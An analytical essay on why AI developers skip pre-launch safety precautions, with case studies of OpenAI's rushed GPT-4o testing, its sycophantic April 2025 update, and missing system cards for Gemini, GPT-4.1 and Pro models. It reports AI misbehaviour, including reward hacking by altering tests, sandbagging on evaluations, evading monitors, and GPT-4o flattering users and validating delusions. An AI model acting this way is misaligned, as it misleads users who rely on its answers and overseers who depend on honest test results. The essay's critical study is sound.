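# Why Basic Safety Precautions Are Skipped When AI Models Are Launched, and Whether the Difficulty of Alignment Excuses It

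## What the ordinary precautions are, and the two questions about them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as systems no more than a year behind the best. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build these models and release new ones every few months.

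Like AI companies, makers of aircraft and medicines sell products that can hurt people in ways nobody foresaw. Over the decades, they have made it routine to test before release, give someone the authority to stop a launch, and plan for failures. AI companies have adopted versions of these precautions but sometimes skip them. Commercial pressure is the obvious explanation. Another possible explanation is that safety work looks pointless to the people who would have to do it, either because alignment remains unsolved or because a competitor will release a similar model anyway.

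### Alignment and the five precautions

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines it in much the same way but adds responsiveness to human oversight. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment, partly because of how models are trained. Developers reward a model for results that score well, and the model can learn to get the score without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might alter the tests that its code keeps failing.

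An ordinary precaution is a safeguard that developers can use before anyone solves alignment. Five of them matter here.

The most familiar precaution is testing a model before release. Developers do this with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tests of whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The company uses questions that specialists wrote about five stages of the work, from the idea to the release of the agent, and checks whether the model can order ingredients online. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it.

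Staged release means giving a model to a small or vetted group first and widening access as evidence of safety accumulates. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. According to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the US government asked the company to limit the preview to "trusted partners" to allow time to assess the model's capabilities, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

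Somebody also needs the power to block a launch. OpenAI's board of directors, for example, can reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model.

A published safety report lets outsiders see how the developer tested a model and what it found. The usual form is a system card (or model card), which should come out with the model. OpenAI has promised that for major launches it will publish the scope of its testing, the results for each category of danger it tracks and its reasons for going ahead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of such cards as uneven, and adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

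Incident response means detecting a problem, limiting the harm, withdrawing or repairing the model, and reporting what happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from before a public launch. A few staff were using a model that could work on one task for a long time, and they saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

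Many companies set out their plans for these precautions in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level could, for instance, give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous biological weapon, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

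These documents set a high bar for what counts as a danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model that flatters its users into bad decisions would probably fall under neither definition. So a company can follow its framework fully and still launch a model without testing it for an everyday failing.

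### What unsolved alignment changes

None of the five precautions depends on the model behaving perfectly. A capability test measures what a model can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. Staged release limits the number of people a bad model can reach. Blocking a launch requires someone with the authority to do it, and a safety report requires candour. Incident response is planned on the assumption that something will fail.

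OpenAI's list of safeguards fairly clearly separates precautions that depend on solving alignment from those that don't. For a model that might cause severe harm on its own initiative, the company names five kinds of argument that the risk is low. Two of them claim that alignment has worked, either because the model applies human values in new situations or because it understands and follows instructions. The other three, which don't depend on alignment, are that the model lacks the ability to act alone, that overseers would catch and stop a harmful action, and that the model has no access to the tools it would need. To check the overseers, OpenAI proposes that testers train a deliberately hostile model and measure how often the monitoring catches it, which they can do without solving alignment.

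Still, the precautions are somewhat less effective while alignment is unsolved, and testing is affected most. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI responds by using better methods to draw out the ability, or else by assuming the worst plausible score. This helps testers judge what a model can do, but it helps much less in predicting whether the model will behave well next month in a setting no tester thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and the company acknowledges that each has limitations.

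A safety report can be no more reliable than the tests behind it, so it is weakened too. Staged release is weakened less. A small group of users may never encounter a rare failure, but real use by a few people exposed the problems with OpenAI's long-running model that the tests had missed. Incident response depends on somebody noticing the incident, which is harder if a model can evade its monitors. The authority to block a launch is unaffected, although whoever holds it has to decide with worse information.

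Developers try to make up for weak safeguards by layering them, so that one failure doesn't let everything through. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth and describes layers that run from training to monitoring after release. Aviation and nuclear power have a more demanding standard, under which operators write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats that standard as a goal to build towards, on the grounds that each new level of capability adds complexity that makes equal rigour hard to reach. This difficulty does limit what a developer can prove, but it is a much weaker reason for not running the tests that exist.

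### From training to public release

Companies differ in how they bring a model to market. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model-evaluation organisation METR, lists shared commitments on when to run evaluations and when to halt development, but notes that every policy is distinct. OpenAI is a convenient example because it has published its procedure in some detail.

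The developer first trains the model on huge amounts of data and then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. Some models can already run code and use tools during training, so testing and monitoring must begin before training ends. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has required automated monitoring of such training for its more capable models. If the monitors raise a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

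Next, the company's own staff use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. Internal deployment works as an early form of staged release.

Before outsiders get access to a model, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can also ask human experts or outside evaluators to examine the model more closely, or request a laboratory study. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It did so for the cyberattack skills of its Astra model in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and further tests in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed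 that the model was over the threshold. When a model is over a threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The advisory group then recommends a launch, more testing or stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's advisory group can only recommend. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and may make it without the group. The chief executive also answers for the company's revenue. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one year at a time. It is odd that these advisers, who have studied the evidence on a finished model, cannot stop its launch, when working staff are supposed to pause a suspicious training run within half an hour.

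At launch, the company publishes the system card. It may also widen access in steps, check customers' identities or limit each customer's use of the model. Afterwards, monitoring and users' complaints alert the company to problems. Following the incident response plan, response teams contain the problem, look for its root cause and report to the authorities where the law requires.

The law requires little in most places. Bengio and colleagues describe most AI risk management as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some practices into legal duties. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists pre-release safety evidence, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop among the gaps. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports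 that the White House has a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it. Brundage and colleagues say AI systems get less rigorous independent scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and they warn against companies "checking their own homework". OpenAI has begun to let in a few outsiders, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as pilot assessors. For the most part, though, a company that skips a precaution is breaking a promise that it made itself and can rewrite. In August 2026, OpenAI said its *Preparedness Framework* no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

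### Cause and excuse

The first question is what causes companies to skip precautions, and the second is whether the difficulty of alignment justifies skipping them. An answer to one doesn't settle the other.

Commercial pressure is one possible cause. A company that releases early can win users, revenue and investors, and every week of testing delays those gains. Speed also affects which tests a company runs. In 2025, OpenAI gave its faster pace of releases as a reason to rely on automated evaluations, with occasional deeper studies.

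The other candidate is perceived futility, the belief that a precaution will not change the outcome. Someone may think that testing is a waste of time because no test can show that a model is safe while alignment is unsolved, or that holding back protects nobody because a competitor will release an equally dangerous model anyway. Researchers use formal models of competition to try to work out when the second belief would be correct. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI has rigorously confirmed the facts, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the rival, and that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise.

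Why a team skipped a precaution and whether it was justified in doing so are separate questions. A team might drop a test to meet a launch date and explain afterwards that the test couldn't have proved the model safe. That explanation may be true without being the reason the team dropped the test. Another team might sincerely believe that testing is futile and be wrong. Finding the cause requires evidence about what people knew, wanted and said at the time, while judging the excuse requires knowing what the precaution could have achieved. For instance, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in 2025 without testing it for flattery, one can ask both why the company went ahead and whether it could have run such a test.

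Six questions help to keep the two apart in any particular case:

1. Which precaution was missing?
2. Was it available at the time, or would someone have had to invent it?
3. What would it have cost in time, money or computing power? (OpenAI puts the cost of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that it monitors, which is a lot. A week's delay might cost more or less than that.)
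4. Who decided to go ahead?
5. What reason did they give, and did they give it before the launch or only afterwards?
6. Was unsolved alignment the obstacle?

The last question needs care because a model can be unaligned at launch without that explaining any gap in the precautions. A company can publish the results of the tests it ran even though no proof exists that its model will never deceive anyone. Outsiders often have to answer the fourth and fifth questions from company statements, leaks and the accounts of former staff, so the evidence about motives is usually weaker than the evidence about which precautions were missing.

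## OpenAI's GPT-4o: a hurried launch and an update not tested for flattery

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, from May 2024 until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. It handled text, images and sound. The six questions apply to two of its releases. OpenAI hurried the safety tests before the first launch, and in April 2025 it released an update it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

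### One week of testing in May 2024

Much of what outsiders know about the first launch comes from a Washington Post report of July 2024, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new set of tests to meet the May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The tests looked for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and were part of the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework was new at the time, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to use it. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

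The testers did the work in one week. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff, and that it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post anonymously that a week was enough, although the timing had been "squeezed". His team had done dry runs beforehand and had lined up human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

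The fallback plan is the best point in OpenAI's favour, because it meant a bad result could change what the company released even if the date stayed fixed. But someone needed time to recognise a bad result, and the team warned the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that reviews the evidence, in advance that its time would be limited. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" the team member told the Post. Held said the company would allow more time in future, but by April 2025 the Financial Times was reporting that OpenAI had cut its testing time substantially.

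Nobody in the Post's article claims that the hurried tests missed a dangerous capability. The staff had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that the company treated its new protocol as an afterthought. That expectation may partly explain the hurry, since people who are confident that a model will pass have little reason to delay its launch until the results are in.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

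Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they argue that GPT-4o was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn people of the danger, and that Altman released the model knowing that it had not been tested enough.

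They allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model on May 14. They say this compressed months of planned evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers look for ways to misuse a model or make it cause harm. Of this, the Post reported only the single week of testing and employees' complaints about it. In the passage about Altman overruling staff, they name no witness or document.

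Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. The Raines say the launch triggered an exodus of safety researchers, beginning with the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, but according to the Post, Sutskever had been absent from the company since the previous November. They also quote the engineer William Saunders on "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had resigned in February 2024, so he was presumably describing earlier products. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, supports their case better. He resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", though he was talking about the company in general.

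The allegation about how OpenAI designed its tests is easier to check. The Raines point to the system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI published in August 2025 and which also has scores for GPT-4o. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% of the time in conversations of several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, even though people talk to it at length. If they are right, the missing precaution was a test that resembled ordinary use. The newer test may have been harder in other ways too, so the length of the conversation might not explain the whole drop.

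Squeezing the tests into a week probably had less to do with Adam Raine's death than the complaint implies. The tests that the Post described were about catastrophes, so OpenAI would have learned little from several more months of them about how its model talks to a suicidal teenager. It might have learned a good deal about that from longer conversations in its everyday safety tests.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes the company's November 2025 answer to the court, in which it called the death a tragedy that was "not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. The company filed the chat transcripts under seal, and in an update that December, OpenAI (2025) wrote that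 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

These claims are still allegations, which OpenAI denies. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination of the case with eleven other ChatGPT lawsuits, which OpenAI supported and Matthew Raine opposed. The Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) deals only with procedure, and it also paused all twelve cases until they had a coordinating trial judge. Late in the year, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families still did not know whether the law can hold the company responsible. By then, eight state attorneys general had also announced suits against OpenAI, all in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

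Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update that made GPT-4o notorious for flattery, so the update could not have contributed to his death. His parents argue that the model was already sycophantic.

### Thumbs-up ratings as a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of the April update and the main source for what happened internally. OpenAI had released several updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the launch. To make an update, staff take a model fresh from its first stage of training, teach it to imitate ideal answers, and then apply reinforcement learning, which uses a set of reward signals to score the model's answers and makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Each signal stands for something OpenAI wants, such as correctness, helpfulness or safety, and their relative weights determine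 which prevails when they conflict.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people tend to click soon after reading an answer, long before they know whether the advice was any good, and many like it when the model agrees with them.

A made-up example shows how such a signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for a tenth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.54. If they count for four tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody intended it. The switch comes when ratings reach a third of the total.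 OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, but it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they might have contributed to the flattery. The system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, probably contributed too. Willison (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who said the update had launched with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects". *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a version of the prompt that a hacker claimed to have extracted, which included an instruction to "match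 the user's vibe".

OpenAI admits that the model not only complimented users excessively but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technology officials, collects examples that users reported. One user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another said that after an hour's conversation it insisted they were a divine messenger.

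### What the reviewers knew before the launch

OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also had safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It had tests for hallucination and deception too, but used them mainly to track progress, and a model that scored badly on them could still be launched.

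Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and had explicitly discouraged it in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but nobody had made that work part of the launch process, and no launch test measured sycophancy.

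The last check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at how they reacted. They seemed to like it, but this was weaker evidence than it must have looked at the time. OpenAI's A/B tests count, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company had trained the model partly to earn good ratings. If ratings favour flattery, the test had the same bias as the training and was unlikely to expose it. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues more broadly that a company that picks its updates by A/B test will end up selecting models for their ability to keep users coming back.

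OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the unease of a few experts. It launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and a week later said that this had been the wrong call. Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results outweigh the experts' vibe checks. His description is fair, but the experts' warning was vague, and a company that stopped for every vague warning would release very little. A sycophancy test would have helped because it could have quantified the problem the experts sensed.

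### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished it the next day. For two days staff monitored early use and feedback, while users posted many examples of the model's flattery on social media. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which was the quickest way to reduce the harm, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took around 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new problems.

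OpenAI's incident response worked. Staff noticed the problem within three days, had a partial fix ready, and could return to an older version. OpenAI also explained itself quickly, first in the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then in a longer account on May 2, where it openly acknowledged the missing test and the ignored warning. OpenAI was less forthcoming with the people affected. Georgetown Law asks how, if at all, the company told users that the answers they had received in those days raised safety concerns.

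Staged release worked less well. OpenAI tried the model on a small group first, but then released it to everyone over about a day and only afterwards monitored it closely for two days. If OpenAI had stopped at 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users for those two days, the flattery would have reached at most about 5 million people. The complaints might also have been fewer and taken longer to notice.

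OpenAI published no safety report for the update either. It describes its testing in system cards for big new launches, but it expected this update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it. The company later acknowledged that its release notes had too little information about the changes.

### Whether OpenAI could have tested for flattery

Tests for sycophancy already existed. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions, one from Anthropic. It also describes a 2023 study in which Anthropic researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and found that preference models, which stand in for human raters during training, often scored a well-written sycophantic answer above an accurate one. OpenAI blames a similar mechanism for the April update, which came more than a year after the finding became public.

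The Model Spec says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and a tester could base a simple test almost directly on that. The tester asks a few hundred factual questions neutrally, asks them again with a mistaken opinion attached, and counts how often the answer changes. Running the same questions on the old and new versions shows whether the update has made the problem worse. All of this can be automated, so it doesn't need evaluators in different cities like those OpenAI had hired for the 2024 tests. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of the cost, but *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025) presented a rough test on April 30, less than a week after the rollout began. The test measured, among other things, whether a model validates obviously irrational beliefs.

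The older tests may not have caught this problem. Testers can easily count how often a model agrees with false statements, but they would find it harder to score how much it encourages an angry person to do something rash, and researchers still disagree about which behaviours are sycophantic. Comparing versions of the model avoids some of this difficulty because testers only have to detect a change, which users did within days without a definition of sycophancy.

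Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, was also unsure what a test would have found. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), posted under the name sjadler on May 8, he wrote that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". But he thought the lack of tests was only part of the problem, and he tested ChatGPT himself to see whether the rollback had fixed its sycophancy. He feared that preventing misbehaviour might be "way harder than today's world can manage".

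A week earlier, Adler had told Goldman that part of the difficulty is that training a model not to flatter may only teach it not to flatter when this would be obvious. The model would then pass a simple test but remain just as sycophantic. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that a full solution would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

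Later evidence supports them. Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel* reports a study of 4,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In 42% of cases, chatbots sided with users whom human readers had judged to be in the wrong. In July 2025, Georgetown Law described flattery as an industry-wide problem, both before the April update and after the rollback. Nobody has found a way to remove the behaviour completely, but people can evidently measure it.

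### What OpenAI promised and what it did

"Our evals won't catch everything," OpenAI wrote in its May 2 account. It argued that tests will sometimes lag behind on subtle or new problems, and that the company learns from real use what matters to people. It offered this as a lesson and admitted that its tests hadn't been broad or deep enough. The point is hard to dispute, and it is a good reason to have monitoring and a rollback plan. But it would be a weak defence of the April launch, because sycophancy was a known failing that OpenAI had discussed internally and written a rule against.

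OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would treat behavioural problems, including those of hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test results looked good. It would release some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback. It would also announce small updates and explain known limitations.

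The evidence that OpenAI kept these promises is patchy. At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for outsiders to verify them. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a joint exercise that, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), examined both companies' public models for sycophancy and other failings. The GPT-5 system card, published the same month, included a sycophancy evaluation on which GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o. So there is public evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy. Its promise to let qualitative warnings block a launch is much harder to check, because outsiders rarely hear what the testers said.

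When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, many users were furious, and within about a day OpenAI said it would bring the older model back, as Futurism reports. Some people evidently wanted the more flattering model, which gives a company a commercial reason to tolerate sycophancy even after learning to measure it.

### The case questions

| Question | Launch, May 2024 | Update, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
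| Which precaution was missing? | Enough time for tests and review | A launch test for sycophancy, and a rule that bad behaviour blocks a launch |
| Was it available? | Yes | Yes, at least in a basic form |
| What would it have cost? | A later launch date | Probably some days of work |
| Who decided? | OpenAI's leaders; the Raines say Altman | OpenAI says only "we" |
| What reason did they give? | None for the date; afterwards, that a week was enough | Afterwards, that users had liked the model |
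| Was unsolved alignment the obstacle? | No | Not to testing, though it makes a lasting cure harder |

OpenAI's motives are the least certain part of this account. The Post's sources describe pressure to meet a deadline, which suggests a commercial motive, but the claim that OpenAI was racing Google's event comes from a lawsuit. The only explanation for the April update is OpenAI's own, written after the public had complained. Georgetown Law asks who was accountable for approving the release, and OpenAI's two accounts don't name anyone.

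In both episodes, the cause looks more like overconfidence in the model than a belief that testing was pointless, which nobody is on record as expressing beforehand. In 2024 the staff expected the model to pass, and in 2025 the company trusted its A/B test. Unsolved alignment helps explain why training produced a flattering model that nobody had asked for, but not why OpenAI had a written rule against flattery and no launch test for it.

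## Shorter testing and missing safety reports, 2025 to 2026

Eleven months after OpenAI's rushed week of testing for GPT-4o, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 11, 2025) reported new complaints from testers that the company was rushing. That spring, Google and OpenAI each released a model without the usual safety report.

### From six months to a few days

The newspaper had spoken to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. According to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but only days with o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester said,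 according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because GPT-4's testers probably had to invent many of the methods that o3's testers could reuse. But o3 was also much more capable, so its testers had more to look for.

OpenAI had also cut back on a test it had promised to run for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. The test involves giving a model extra training on specialist data and seeing how much better it becomes at dangerous tasks, which takes time, custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, weaker models. The Decoder adds that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, included such a result for GPT-4o but for nothing newer. As far as outsiders could tell, OpenAI had skipped the test on its newer models rather than shortening it.

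The sources blamed competition and said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Their account is better evidence of commercial pressure than the Raines' claim about Google's 2024 event, because it comes from people close to the tests. Still, testers don't necessarily know why executives choose a launch date.

### Tests on an unfinished model

Some of the tests were on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, rather than on the version OpenAI released. Testing a checkpoint saves time because testers can start before training ends. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that relying on these tests was bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

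A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. If a company adds safeguards to any model that scores 60 or more on a test of dangerous biology, a checkpoint that scores 55 won't trigger them. If the remaining training adds seven points, the final model would score 62, but the company releases it without the safeguards and reports the 55. A checkpoint score above the threshold is a more reliable guide to the final model than one below it, because further training seldom makes a model much less capable. If the checkpoint had scored 65, the final model would probably have scored at least 60 too.

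Behaviour is harder to predict than capability, because a little extra training can change it in any direction. OpenAI encountered this problem two weeks after the Financial Times article, when its update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users.

This problem is fairly easy to fix. A company can run its automated tests on both the checkpoint and the final model, and bring the experts back only if the scores differ. OpenAI may well have been right that its versions were nearly identical, but outsiders would need both sets of scores to check.

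### Faster tests and fewer days

OpenAI defended its schedule mainly by citing automation. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also argued that nobody has set a standard for tests with extra training, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the article, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated *Preparedness Framework*.

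Automation is a reasonable defence of shorter testing, up to a point. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing took place. A team that can do in an afternoon what used to take a month should not be required to spend longer on it.

However, automated tests only find what somebody thought to look for. Outside experts need time to get to know a new model, follow up on anything odd and argue about what it means, and the company needs time to fix what they find. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, the only warning came from staff who had talked to the model. OpenAI's argument explains how it could run the old tests faster, but not why it left out the tests that automation can't replace.

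### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, in late March 2025 without a model card. On April 2, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that makes Gemini, said that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, the company still hadn't published one, according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google also didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had examined the model. The company had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

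Google promised the report by calling it "forthcoming", but that didn't explain the delay. If Google had tested the model before release, it already had the results and only had to write them up. A late report is still useful to researchers, but it doesn't help customers who had to decide in the first weeks whether to trust the model.

Other companies besides Google had similar lapses. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card. Critics called Meta's safety report on Llama 4 too short and vague, and in July xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report.

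### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, three days after the Financial Times article. The company said the model beat some of its other models on certain tests, particularly in programming. OpenAI didn't publish a system card with the release or promise one later. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo's explanation that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

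OpenAI at least gave a reason, and it fits the wording of an earlier promise. In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to publish reports on major releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time. If GPT-4.1 wasn't one of those, OpenAI didn't break that promise by leaving out the report.

It is a weak reason in other respects. OpenAI usually published a system card with its models, so customers could expect one. Jurinčić, an outside tester at the security company SplxAI, told CyberScoop that he saw less of a difference than OpenAI did between a frontier model and a retrained version of an older one. In its marketing, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses, and Jurinčić expected many of those businesses to switch. A model that thousands of businesses use can do a lot of harm even if it isn't the most capable one available.

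### GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI's Pro models were among the most capable in the world when they came out. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026. Outside researchers looked for a system card for each and found none. The card OpenAI released alongside GPT-5.4 Pro covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, the standard version.

The researchers had found the gap by accident. They meant to run a set of biology research questions on GPT-5.2 Thinking but ran them on the Pro version instead, a mistake that cost them $6,000. The scores were noticeably higher than they expected, and when they looked for OpenAI's own safety results to compare, they couldn't find any.

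A Pro model is probably the standard model with more computing power, which it uses to work through a problem several times in parallel and choose the best answer. OpenAI had used this argument before. When it released o3-pro in 2025, it said the underlying model was the same as o3 and referred readers to the o3 card. For GPT-5 Pro, it said it hadn't repeated its safety tests because the standard version's results were strong proxies. The researchers at first thought the missing cards were a new practice, and corrected their account when readers pointed out the earlier cases.

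But OpenAI's exception for GPT-5 Pro weakens the general argument. OpenAI ran its biology tests on the Pro version because the extra computing power can raise scores and the standard model was already near the High threshold. By that reasoning, a Pro model needs its own capability tests whenever the standard version is close to a threshold or nobody knows how close it is. The accidental result for GPT-5.2 Pro suggests that the difference between versions can be large enough to matter.

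OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered the researchers directly. By the time they wrote, it had not explicitly said that the "same model" explanation also applied to GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro, though its documentation implied it. After o3-pro, Miles Brundage, first author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, had asked companies to at least say so if they decide a full assessment isn't worth the time.

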